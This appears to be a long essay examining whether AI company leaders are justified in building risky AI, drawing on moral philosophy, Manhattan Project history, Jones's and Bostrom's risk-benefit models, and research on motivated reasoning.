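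Glover also argues that harms too small to notice still count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a company that speeds up the race by an amount too small to measure cannot treat *a* as zero.

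Glover's scientist claims that taking the job makes no difference, but Amodei claims that building makes things better. Amodei's argument is closer to a case from Bernard Williams, which Glover also discusses. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives when a traveller called Jim arrives, and they offer to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other one himself. Williams thought it was not obvious that Jim should accept, because what Jim himself does matters morally, as well as how many people die.

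Glover calls a similar view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line the novelist quoted in his Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. He objects that people who refuse in order to remain blameless leave others to suffer the consequences. He still admires many who live by the principle, but thinks we easily confuse admiring someone's character with approving of their actions.

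Anyone who argues that you may not do wrong just because someone else would must also explain why building AI is wrong. One possible reason is that it exposes everyone to a serious risk of death without their consent, which could be wrong even if it lowers the total risk. In that case, no value of *a* would excuse a builder. Amodei would reject the comparison with Glover's scientist because he does not think it would be better if nobody built AI. Jim's situation also differs from that of a company head, because Jim knows that the soldiers will shoot, while the company head relies on his own estimate of what his rivals will do.

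Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), teaching notes on Glover's essay, also describes the worry that if people generally believed a seemingly wrong act is fine when it makes no difference, they would rationalize all sorts of terrible behaviour. Glover answers that someone could hold the doctrine and keep it secret. But AI leaders have made their version public, so a careless developer can use it as easily as a careful one.

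Another philosopher, Derek Parfit, described a case in his 1984 book in which two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither man made a difference to whether the victim died, so Parfit argued that we must count the effects of what they did together. He took this back in *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), writing that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that each person acts rightly if he brings about the best result he can, given what the others do, even when the group acts wrongly because together they could have done better. On this view, a leader who builds because his rivals certainly will may act rightly while the industry as a whole acts wrongly.

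But Parfit also holds that people should act on what they have reason to believe. He imagines ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts, with equal odds of being in either. Closing one of two floodgates would save all ten if they are in the right shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing a third would save nine wherever they are. The right choice is to close the third gate, even though one of the other two would certainly save everyone. A leader who can't tell whether *a* is 0.02 or 0.05 might likewise do best with a middle course, such as working on safety without trying to lead the race. Parfit also wrote that if a person's beliefs are unreasonable, "they cannot justify his acts," so the leader's beliefs about his rivals and his own carefulness must be reasonable.

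Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that the position Parfit gave up is not about the worth of mere participation, so someone could count a group's effects without thinking that belonging to the group makes an act wrong. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects the position and suggests that when one person's act makes no difference, whether it is permissible depends on that person's intentions. By that standard, two companies with the same effect on the risk could deserve different verdicts if one builds to make AI safer and the other to win.

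## Manhattan Project scientists who built a weapon they feared

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, joined by British scientists, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of its physicists dreaded the weapon but worked on it because they thought Germany would otherwise get it first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to having a bomb, yet the project continued. AI leaders have never faced that situation, since their rivals are plainly still building. The physicists' conduct is therefore some evidence of how people behave when the main reason to think someone worse would build it anyway is gone.

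### Fear of a German bomb

In 1938 two chemists in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms. Physicists elsewhere soon realized that uranium might make an explosive. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter telling President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible. People feared that Nazi scientists were already building one, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of the documentary *Day After Trinity*. Even so, Roosevelt's programme stayed small until the United States entered the war in December 1941.

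According to a lecture published by the Atomic Photographers Guild, the letter is now more famous than the MAUD Report, a British study of whether a bomb was feasible. Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist who took part in the British work, later said he had not dropped the idea in 1940 because Britain was at war and "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea". Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a compilation of the scientists' statements, also quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. He told a colleague he did not think the Nazis left them any choice but to build it.

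Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, took months to reach the same conclusion. In August 1939 he went home and asked his old professor whether he should work on a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat recalls that the professor left it to his conscience but added that he would not do it himself. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat set his scruples aside because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as saying he never envisaged using it, "not even against the Germans".

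Some scientists refused to join the project. According to a discussion published by Caltech, one was Lise Meitner, Frisch's aunt, who had fled Germany for Sweden.

The people who ran the project had wider aims than Rotblat did. In a book excerpted in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (fiefoe, 2021), the historian Richard Rhodes writes that any nation might have learned to build the bomb, so the race was "not merely against Germany". He sees signs that Roosevelt worried less about a German bomb than about the long-term consequences of such a weapon. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay, describes a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admitted that he could not vouch for the exact words, and in the 1989 interview he remembered Groves calling this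 one purpose of the project, not the only real one. Either version suggests that Groves could still have a reason to build the bomb even if news about Germany removed the scientists' reason.

### What Allied intelligence found

In autumn 1943 Groves set up the Alsos Mission, a small team that followed the advancing armies to learn how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. He had reason to worry, The New York Review of Books explains, because Germany was stockpiling heavy water and nobody could think of a use for it except to start a chain reaction in uranium. In late 1944 the team entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project.

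Rotblat said that James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, had told him even earlier, in October 1944, that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised his interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, who dated the Alsos discovery to December and believed that Los Alamos heard about it much later. Rotblat was certain of the month and thought Chadwick had seen earlier intelligence. A second article in The New York Review of Books assumes that the Strasbourg findings reached Rotblat through Groves and Chadwick.

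On either account, Rotblat knew that Germany was no longer building a bomb, and most of his colleagues did not. A physicist who stayed through the winter of 1944–45 might honestly have thought that Germany was still a threat. Nobody could think so after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but the laboratory kept working and tested the first bomb ten weeks later, on 16 July.

### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

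Rotblat began to doubt his purpose soon after he reached Los Alamos in January 1944. He saw how much labour and money the Americans needed, and concluded that Germany could hardly do the same while fighting a war. But he stayed for most of the year because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life. Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union, added to his unease. When he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave.

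Security officers then produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, but he showed that the agents had invented much of it. The officers let him go on condition that he kept his reason to himself, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

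Because of the officers' condition, Rotblat's colleagues thought he had gone home for family reasons, so his refusal could not serve as an example to them. Robert Wilson, who headed the research division at Los Alamos, said decades later that he did not know "of a single instance" of anyone leaving or even suggesting it.

Rotblat later listed the reasons other scientists gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their predictions would come true. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

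Rotblat gathered this from private conversations, and as the one who left, he may have judged the others harshly. He also had less to lose than many of them. He was still a Polish citizen and had brought all his belongings to Los Alamos so that he could go straight home after the war. A career in American physics probably mattered little to him. He told Sherwin that he felt a special responsibility because, as far as he knew at the time, he had started the British work. But in 1985 he would not claim to be a better man than his colleagues, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

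### Wilson's meeting and the new reasons

Early in 1945, probably between January and April, Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, but came and dominated the discussion. About twenty people argued in a cold building about why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Wilson describes the meeting in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982.

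Oppenheimer pointed out that the founding conference of the United Nations would soon open in San Francisco. He argued that if the delegates organized the peace without knowing about the bomb, they would be planning for the wrong world. The scientists also suspected that the army would try to keep the bomb secret after the war if it had not been demonstrated. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it so that nations could make peace with full knowledge of it.

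Wilson himself called this a "rationalization", but it was a serious argument, since a secret weapon might well have undermined the peace. However, the argument had a deadline, and the project missed it. The conference opened on 25 April, the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, and the first test was three weeks later. This was the second time the work had continued after a reason some of the scientists gave for it no longer applied.

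Wilson felt betrayed when the United States bombed Japan without a demonstration, and remembered being physically sick. He gave up his security clearance after the war. *Word and Silence* reproduces a statement in which he said he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany fell, and could not understand why he had not. He compared himself and his colleagues to automatons programmed for a single task. Victor Weisskopf, who had attended the meeting, said that quitting "did not even cross my mind". In the second part of the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's film *The Day after Trinity*, Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist, says he thought the fear of fascism had justified the work but that it would have been good to stop sooner, perhaps when Germany surrendered.

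Those who stayed could answer that the war was not over. American troops were preparing to land in Japan, and Robert Crohn, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, says in the film that the expected casualties were "astronomical". When Oppenheimer later said that physicists had known sin, many veterans of the laboratory were furious, because they thought they had done honest work to win a war. They had a point, since they were not necessarily fooling themselves when they found a good new reason to continue after the old one failed.

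After the war, however, Oppenheimer hardly mentioned an enemy when he explained why he had built the bomb. In November 1945 he told the Los Alamos scientists that they had built it because it was "an organic necessity", and that "if you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing". He also said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. If that was his real motive, he might have built the bomb without any German threat. But he may have been generalizing afterwards about a choice that had felt forced at the time. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist at Los Alamos, remembered a spirit of belonging that he had not seen in other wartime groups. He said people there felt that it was "the great time of their lives". Leaving would have meant deserting their friends in the middle of the most exciting work they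 had ever done.

### The attempts to limit the bomb's use

Scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago made the most organized attempts at restraint. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a committee there under James Franck, proposed that the government demonstrate the bomb before using it on a target. A Scientific Panel made up of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and the Chicago laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, then advised the government that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel also leaned towards the view that using the bomb would improve international prospects, since preventing war mattered more than getting rid of one weapon. Only months earlier, Oppenheimer had helped persuade Wilson's group to keep working towards a demonstration.

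Szilard, who had helped to start the programme, now tried to restrain it. He later recalled that he no longer expected to change the government's mind but wanted scientists to go on record. The version of his petition dated 3 July asked the president to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, according to a note published with it in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*. He sent copies to colleagues at the Oak Ridge and Los Alamos sites. In Szilard (1945), *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded them that people condemned Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes, and warned that the scientists would have far less excuse for silence. The copy addressed to the physicist Edward Teller, Szilard (1945), *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, says the petition rested on "purely moral considerations".

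Szilard softened the text to win more support. The final version, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it. The signers included the physicist Eugene Wigner and one of the laboratory's assistant directors, as well as junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. About a dozen worked in biology or health.

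The signatories wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. By their own account, their original reason for building the bomb was gone. They asked for conditions on its use but did not ask anyone to stop making it.

Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, until August. Stimson was in Europe with President Truman, and his assistant filed it as secret, so neither man ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date each had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition from the archives, thinks they probably used the lists to retaliate.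 The lists alone do not prove retaliation, but scientists who had kept quiet to protect their careers would have felt justified.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The builders also had to consider whether an explosion might end the world without a war. Teller had suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another. If those reactions released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, they could spread through the atmosphere. This danger is closer than an arms race to what AI leaders fear, because the builders could have caused the disaster by accident in a test.

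At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to work out whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. According to a forum post by undefined314, Bethe said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had settled the question by showing that ignition was "incredibly impossible". The written report, *Ignition of the atmosphere with nuclear bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946), came nine months after the first test, so it cannot establish how much of the calculation the scientists had finished before the test.

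The calculation compares two rates. Colliding nitrogen nuclei release energy into the hot air, while electrons radiate energy out of it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it, so everything depends on the ratio

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

which must stay above 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so Konopinski and his colleagues chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, two nuclei react whenever they come close enough to touch, and every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin became uncomfortably small at the most extreme ones.

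They then asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. It would have to heat a sphere more than 50 metres in radius, because the energy would escape from anything smaller. That would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, with all the energy going into the air. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. In a larger sphere, radiation would carry off still more energy because it would scatter from the hot electrons before escaping.

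Konopinski and colleagues were more cautious than Bethe's recollection suggests. They found it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction would spread, but wrote that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and that more work was highly desirable. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the earth and radioactive contamination.

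According to a popular story, Compton decided in advance that he would stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million. The evidence for this is poor. The same number also circulates as an estimate of the actual risk. Clark (2001) mentions it in that sense in *Re*, a message to a mailing list, but admits he cannot remember where he heard it. Neither the limit nor the estimate appears in the 1946 report, which gives energy ratios but no probability of disaster.

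If Compton did set that limit, the bottom of Musk's range of 10% to 20% is more than 30,000 times higher. But Musk's figure is a guess, so the size of the gap means little. A more telling difference is that the physicists could make the most dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain and still find a margin of safety. Nobody can currently do that for superintelligence, because under the most dangerous assumptions developers fail to align it and people lose control.

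### Oppenheimer and the AI leaders

Altman once proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. At a lunch in New York in December 2025, someone asked him whether he felt like Oppenheimer. He replied that AI would "transform the trajectory of human history" and that he felt the weight of responsibility, the Cyprus Mail reports. Musk has compared AI with nuclear weapons more than he has compared the people who build them. In September 2026, he referred to his 2014 post saying that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to Denver7. Neither man said in these remarks what he would do if his rivals dropped out.

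The heads of AI companies have more power to stop their projects than most of the physicists had. Rotblat could withdraw only his own labour, and the army finished the bomb without him. Chief executives can halt a whole company's work, which makes their position closer to Groves's. They also work in peacetime, so they cannot justify continuing by saying that soldiers will die if they delay.

Money makes the physicists' example more worrying for AI. The physicists had no financial stake in the bomb, and curiosity, comradeship and momentum were enough to keep nearly all of them at work. AI leaders can feel all of these and also stand to gain or lose fortunes. On the other hand, secrecy helped the Manhattan Project continue unchallenged. Groves could hold back a petition, and his officers could silence the one man who left. Coxon, by contrast, said publicly why he was leaving Anthropic, and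 within days the heads of several companies were calling for a slowdown.

Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb, to deter Germany, was specific enough to be disproved, and he left once he learned that Germany had no bomb. An AI leader who says that someone else will build frontier AI anyway may mean any of several companies or countries, now or later, and no intelligence mission could establish that all of them had given up. Amodei's condition for stopping is that Anthropic's leaders no longer believe developers can build AI safely, which an outsider would have great difficulty checking.

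## Accepting the risk for the sake of the benefits

A leader with no rivals might still build a dangerous AI because he thought the benefits were worth the risk. This explanation, the accepted gamble, doesn't depend on what other developers would do, so evidence that they would stop wouldn't refute it. However, the benefits would have to be very large.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". Someone who believes this would expect each year of delay to mean more deaths from diseases that AI could have cured.

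Musk's willingness to board a rocket that might well explode reflects the same kind of reasoning. Altman has ruled out any gamble with humanity. If he means it, accepting the risk for the sake of the benefits explains his choice to keep building only if he thinks the risk is too low to count as a gamble.

### How good the prize must be

Economists compare risky choices by their expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the future without advanced AI has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and a future in which AI succeeds has a value of V. If *p* is the probability of extinction, building has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × V. That is better than not building if

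*p* < 1 − 1/V

At a 25% risk, V must be more than 1.33, so success would have to make the future at least a third better than it would otherwise be. Whether a technology that could make everyone rich would improve the future that much depends heavily on how quickly extra money matters less to people as they get richer.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) worked out how much risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people run it, and each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a probability Jones admits he made up.

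People have more to lose as they get richer, so at some point another year of growth is no longer worth another year of risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption per person. His rule is to keep running the AI until that multiple rises to the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example.

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 times consumption only when people are about 55 times richer (e⁴), which takes 40 years at 10% annual growth. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, their chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. A society with these preferences should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the growth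 rate divided by the risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6 times consumption, so the same society should never turn the AI on.

Jones then considers cases where extra consumption loses its value faster than under logarithmic utility, for which the parameter γ (gamma) is 1. When γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, becoming 57% richer at a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

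The results change so much because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With γ at 2, the average American today has a well-being of 6 on the model's scale, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

In a second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, compares this maximum to what Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter". Jones also considers an AI that doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

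| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk of extinction when γ is 2, partly because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually make people much richer without AI. Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk far more. Jones explains that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change how long people can expect to live, and an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra money does.

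If Amodei's 25% were a probability of extinction, it would be about five times the highest risk that 10% growth alone could justify when γ is 2. It would be just low enough if AI also doubled lifespans. A leader who accepts that much risk therefore has to expect medical gains something like those Amodei hopes for, unless he values extra wealth much more than Jones assumes in his more cautious cases.

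When γ is 2, Jones's formula implies that an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7% for 10% growth, but a leader who consumes ten times as much should accept only about 0.14%. Jones warned that AI entrepreneurs might be more tolerant of risk than other people and so "more willing to take these gambles", as quoted in SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. In the model, that would mean they have a lower γ than the people whose lives they are risking.

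### Bostrom's case for the people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk, centres his argument on longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

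Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose risk of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Building immediately, as opposed to never, then lengthens the average life if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

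Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should therefore move faster.

An average doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed, however. If AI were certain to kill 97% of people and give each survivor 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, which would count as acceptable under the formula. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

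### The people who have not agreed

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing his passengers, a family of three. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example makes the AI gamble look more foolish than it is, because AI could give people centuries of life rather than five minutes. But the taxi passengers, like Bostrom's patient, can refuse the risk, whereas AI companies have not asked the public for consent.

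In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström says that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's calculation assumes. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

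A defender of building can answer that nobody has consented to waiting either. Someone with a fatal illness might want to take the risk, and a ban would remove her only chance. Bostrom's remark that no available path is free of risk supports this answer. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and a company that released a fatal system would have killed people. This answer also gives no reason why the head of a company should decide between the sick, who want to hurry, and the healthy, who can wait.

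Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would allow time for public debate. This partly answers Häggström's objection, but a say in how people use AI is less than a say in whether companies build it.

### The people not yet born

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and says he has left future generations for later work. Leaving them out makes an enormous difference. In a 2013 paper, which Häggström quotes, Bostrom valued cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. About 170,000 people die each day, so 100 million die in about 19 months. By that valuation, a 19-month delay that cut the risk by that amount would be worthwhile even if superintelligence could have saved everyone who died in the meantime.

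Häggström suspects that the restriction lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it as the result of one perspective. Bostrom says that his analysis alone supports no particular policy. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argued that existing people care about the future too. Governments, the critic said, plan decades ahead for the climate and nuclear waste, and almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive still led happy lives. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on these long-term problems. He also defended working out what follows from one moral view at a time, as he had done for future generations in earlier papers.

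Bostrom is probably right about what governments spend, but his critic's objection doesn't depend on people caring about the future as much as the present. As long as they consider extinction worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time, the acceptable risk would be below 97%, perhaps far below it.

Jones shows that counting future people can also favour taking the risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. In that calculation, however, a society that rejects AI keeps its old death rate forever. If people could gain the same longevity later or by safer means, they would have much less reason to risk extinction for it now.

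### Waiting for a safer system

Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer lower the risk. Bostrom calculates how long the delay should be. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but about one person in forty dies in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. After one year the risk is 18%, so the chance of survival has risen from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. That barely makes up for the deaths during the year, and later years bring smaller improvements. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is 8.1 months, by which time the risk is about 18.6%. If the risk starts at 25%, it takes about 2.8 years to fall to the same level. The best delay is longer for someone who values the near future more. With a 3% annual discount rate, it is 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20%.

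These delays are short partly because Bostrom assumes that people will keep dying at the present rate until superintelligence arrives. He admits that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Amodei's own examples suggest that this possibility is worth taking seriously, since medicine found the cure for his father's disease and the treatment for his cancer without superintelligence. His family history is a good reason to want faster medical research, but a weaker one to want the most powerful AI as soon as possible.

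Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the actual system. He recommends moving quickly until then. Summarizing the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) notes that critics might compare this advice to telling someone to catch a falling knife. Developers who speed towards the danger have to recognize the right moment to stop and be able to do so, and Bostrom assumes in his calculations that they can.

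### What a gambler would do without rivals

If a leader builds only because someone less careful would otherwise take his place, he would no longer have a reason to run the risk once every rival had credibly stopped for good. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in that situation. A leader who accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits would carry on, because the benefits would be as attractive as before.

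A leader who accepts the gamble might still slow down first. Bostrom calculates that a gambler who faced a 25% risk and had no competitors would wait almost three years, then launch with a nearly one in five chance that everyone would die. A leader's support for a slowdown therefore doesn't show that he rejects the gamble. The highest risk he would accept if he had no competitors is more revealing.

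Amodei calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. It might be infeasible because rivals would ignore it, but calling it undesirable means he would want to continue even if they all agreed to stop. To that extent, the benefits are a separate reason for him to keep building. He also expects careful work to make the risks "very small", so whether he is a gambler in Bostrom's sense depends on how small he means.

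If a safe drug stopped ageing, a leader who accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits would have much less reason to hurry, but one who worries about careless rivals would have as much reason to build as before. Musk has given both kinds of reason, but only the one in his answer about the rocket would still apply if the race ended.

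## How money, power and commitment can bend judgement

Leaders who sincerely say that their rivals are more reckless, or that the benefits are worth the danger, may still be rationalizing, a process psychologists call motivated reasoning.

### How a wish becomes a belief

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account of how motives bias reasoning in a 1990 review article, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She argued that people want to be rational, so they can hold on to a belief they like only if they find a justification that would persuade an impartial observer. But their motive affects how they search. They tend to remember facts that support a claim they hope is true and stop once they have enough, whereas they keep looking for flaws in a claim they hope is false. Either way they end up with real reasons, and they feel objective because they don't notice that the opposite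 wish would have led them to different ones.

In an earlier experiment, Kunda gave men and women an article linking caffeine to a disease that affects women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among the men, who had nothing to fear from the disease. Heavy coffee drinkers were therefore more sceptical only when the evidence threatened them.

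An AI leader could make the same mistake without ignoring any evidence. He might accept a plausible argument for building but demand proof before accepting an argument for stopping. Nobody can prove much about superintelligence, so he would always find the case for stopping too weak.

### An experiment with a lawsuit

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published the best-known experiment on self-serving judgements of fairness. They used a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned participants to play the motorcyclist or the driver and gave both sides the same documents. Each participant guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. The pairs then bargained. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award determined the payment.

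The motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers' on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Other participants learned their side only after reading the documents. The gap between their two sides' guesses was only about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. By the time they guessed, both groups had the same information and incentives, so most of the bias must have arisen while people were reading, as Kunda's account predicts.

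Participants who read a warning about the bias expected their opponents to be biased but did not correct their own guesses. But asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

In a 1997 review, Babcock and Loewenstein reported the same pattern among undergraduates and law students, and in real pay disputes between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When asked which districts were comparable to their own, the unions listed better-paid ones than the boards did, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed most. Random assignment also protects the experiment from a common objection to studies of political bias, which is that people on opposite sides may reasonably read evidence differently because they started with different beliefs.

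These findings are good evidence that the bias exists, but they come largely from one circle of researchers, who used the same lawsuit repeatedly. They also don't show how strong the bias would be in someone with billions at stake. Chief executives have years to persuade themselves, while the students had half an hour and could win only a few dollars. But executives also have expert critics and a much stronger reason to get the answer right.

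### Which beliefs would have to change

A leader who isn't convinced that AI is safe can still rationalize building it by overestimating how careful his company is or how likely others are to build it anyway.

Small errors of judgement are enough to change a company's decision about whether to join the race, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a rival's conduct decides the outcome. If the company enters, it has a one in four chance of deciding the outcome instead, but it also makes a rival's AI 2 percentage points more dangerous. In the last row of the table, there is a 10% chance that nobody else would build. In that case, there is no risk if the company stays out and a 20% risk if it builds alone.

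| What the leader believes (invented) | Risk if the company stays out | Risk if it enters | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are 10 points safer than our rivals, who will certainly build | 30% | 29% | Enter |
| We are 5 points safer than our rivals, who will certainly build | 30% | 30.25% | Stay out |
| We are 10 points safer than our rivals, who will build with 90% probability | 27% | 28.1% | Stay out |

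If all three leaders entered the race, each would tell a reporter that the risk was about 28% to 30%, but only the first would make people safer by entering. A leader whose unbiased judgement put him in either of the other rows could move to the first row by slightly exaggerating one belief, and his estimate of the risk would hardly change. So his warnings could be entirely sincere. He might even have a motive to exaggerate the danger from his rivals, because doing so makes a careful company seem more necessary.

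Anthropic's founders have said in writing that they trust themselves to be careful. In its filing for the sale of shares, the company called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also described a "truth-seeking" culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". The second belief is especially convenient, because if capability and safety always reinforced each other, the company would never have to choose between them. But the filing is partly meant to sell shares, so it may not reflect how the founders talk among themselves.

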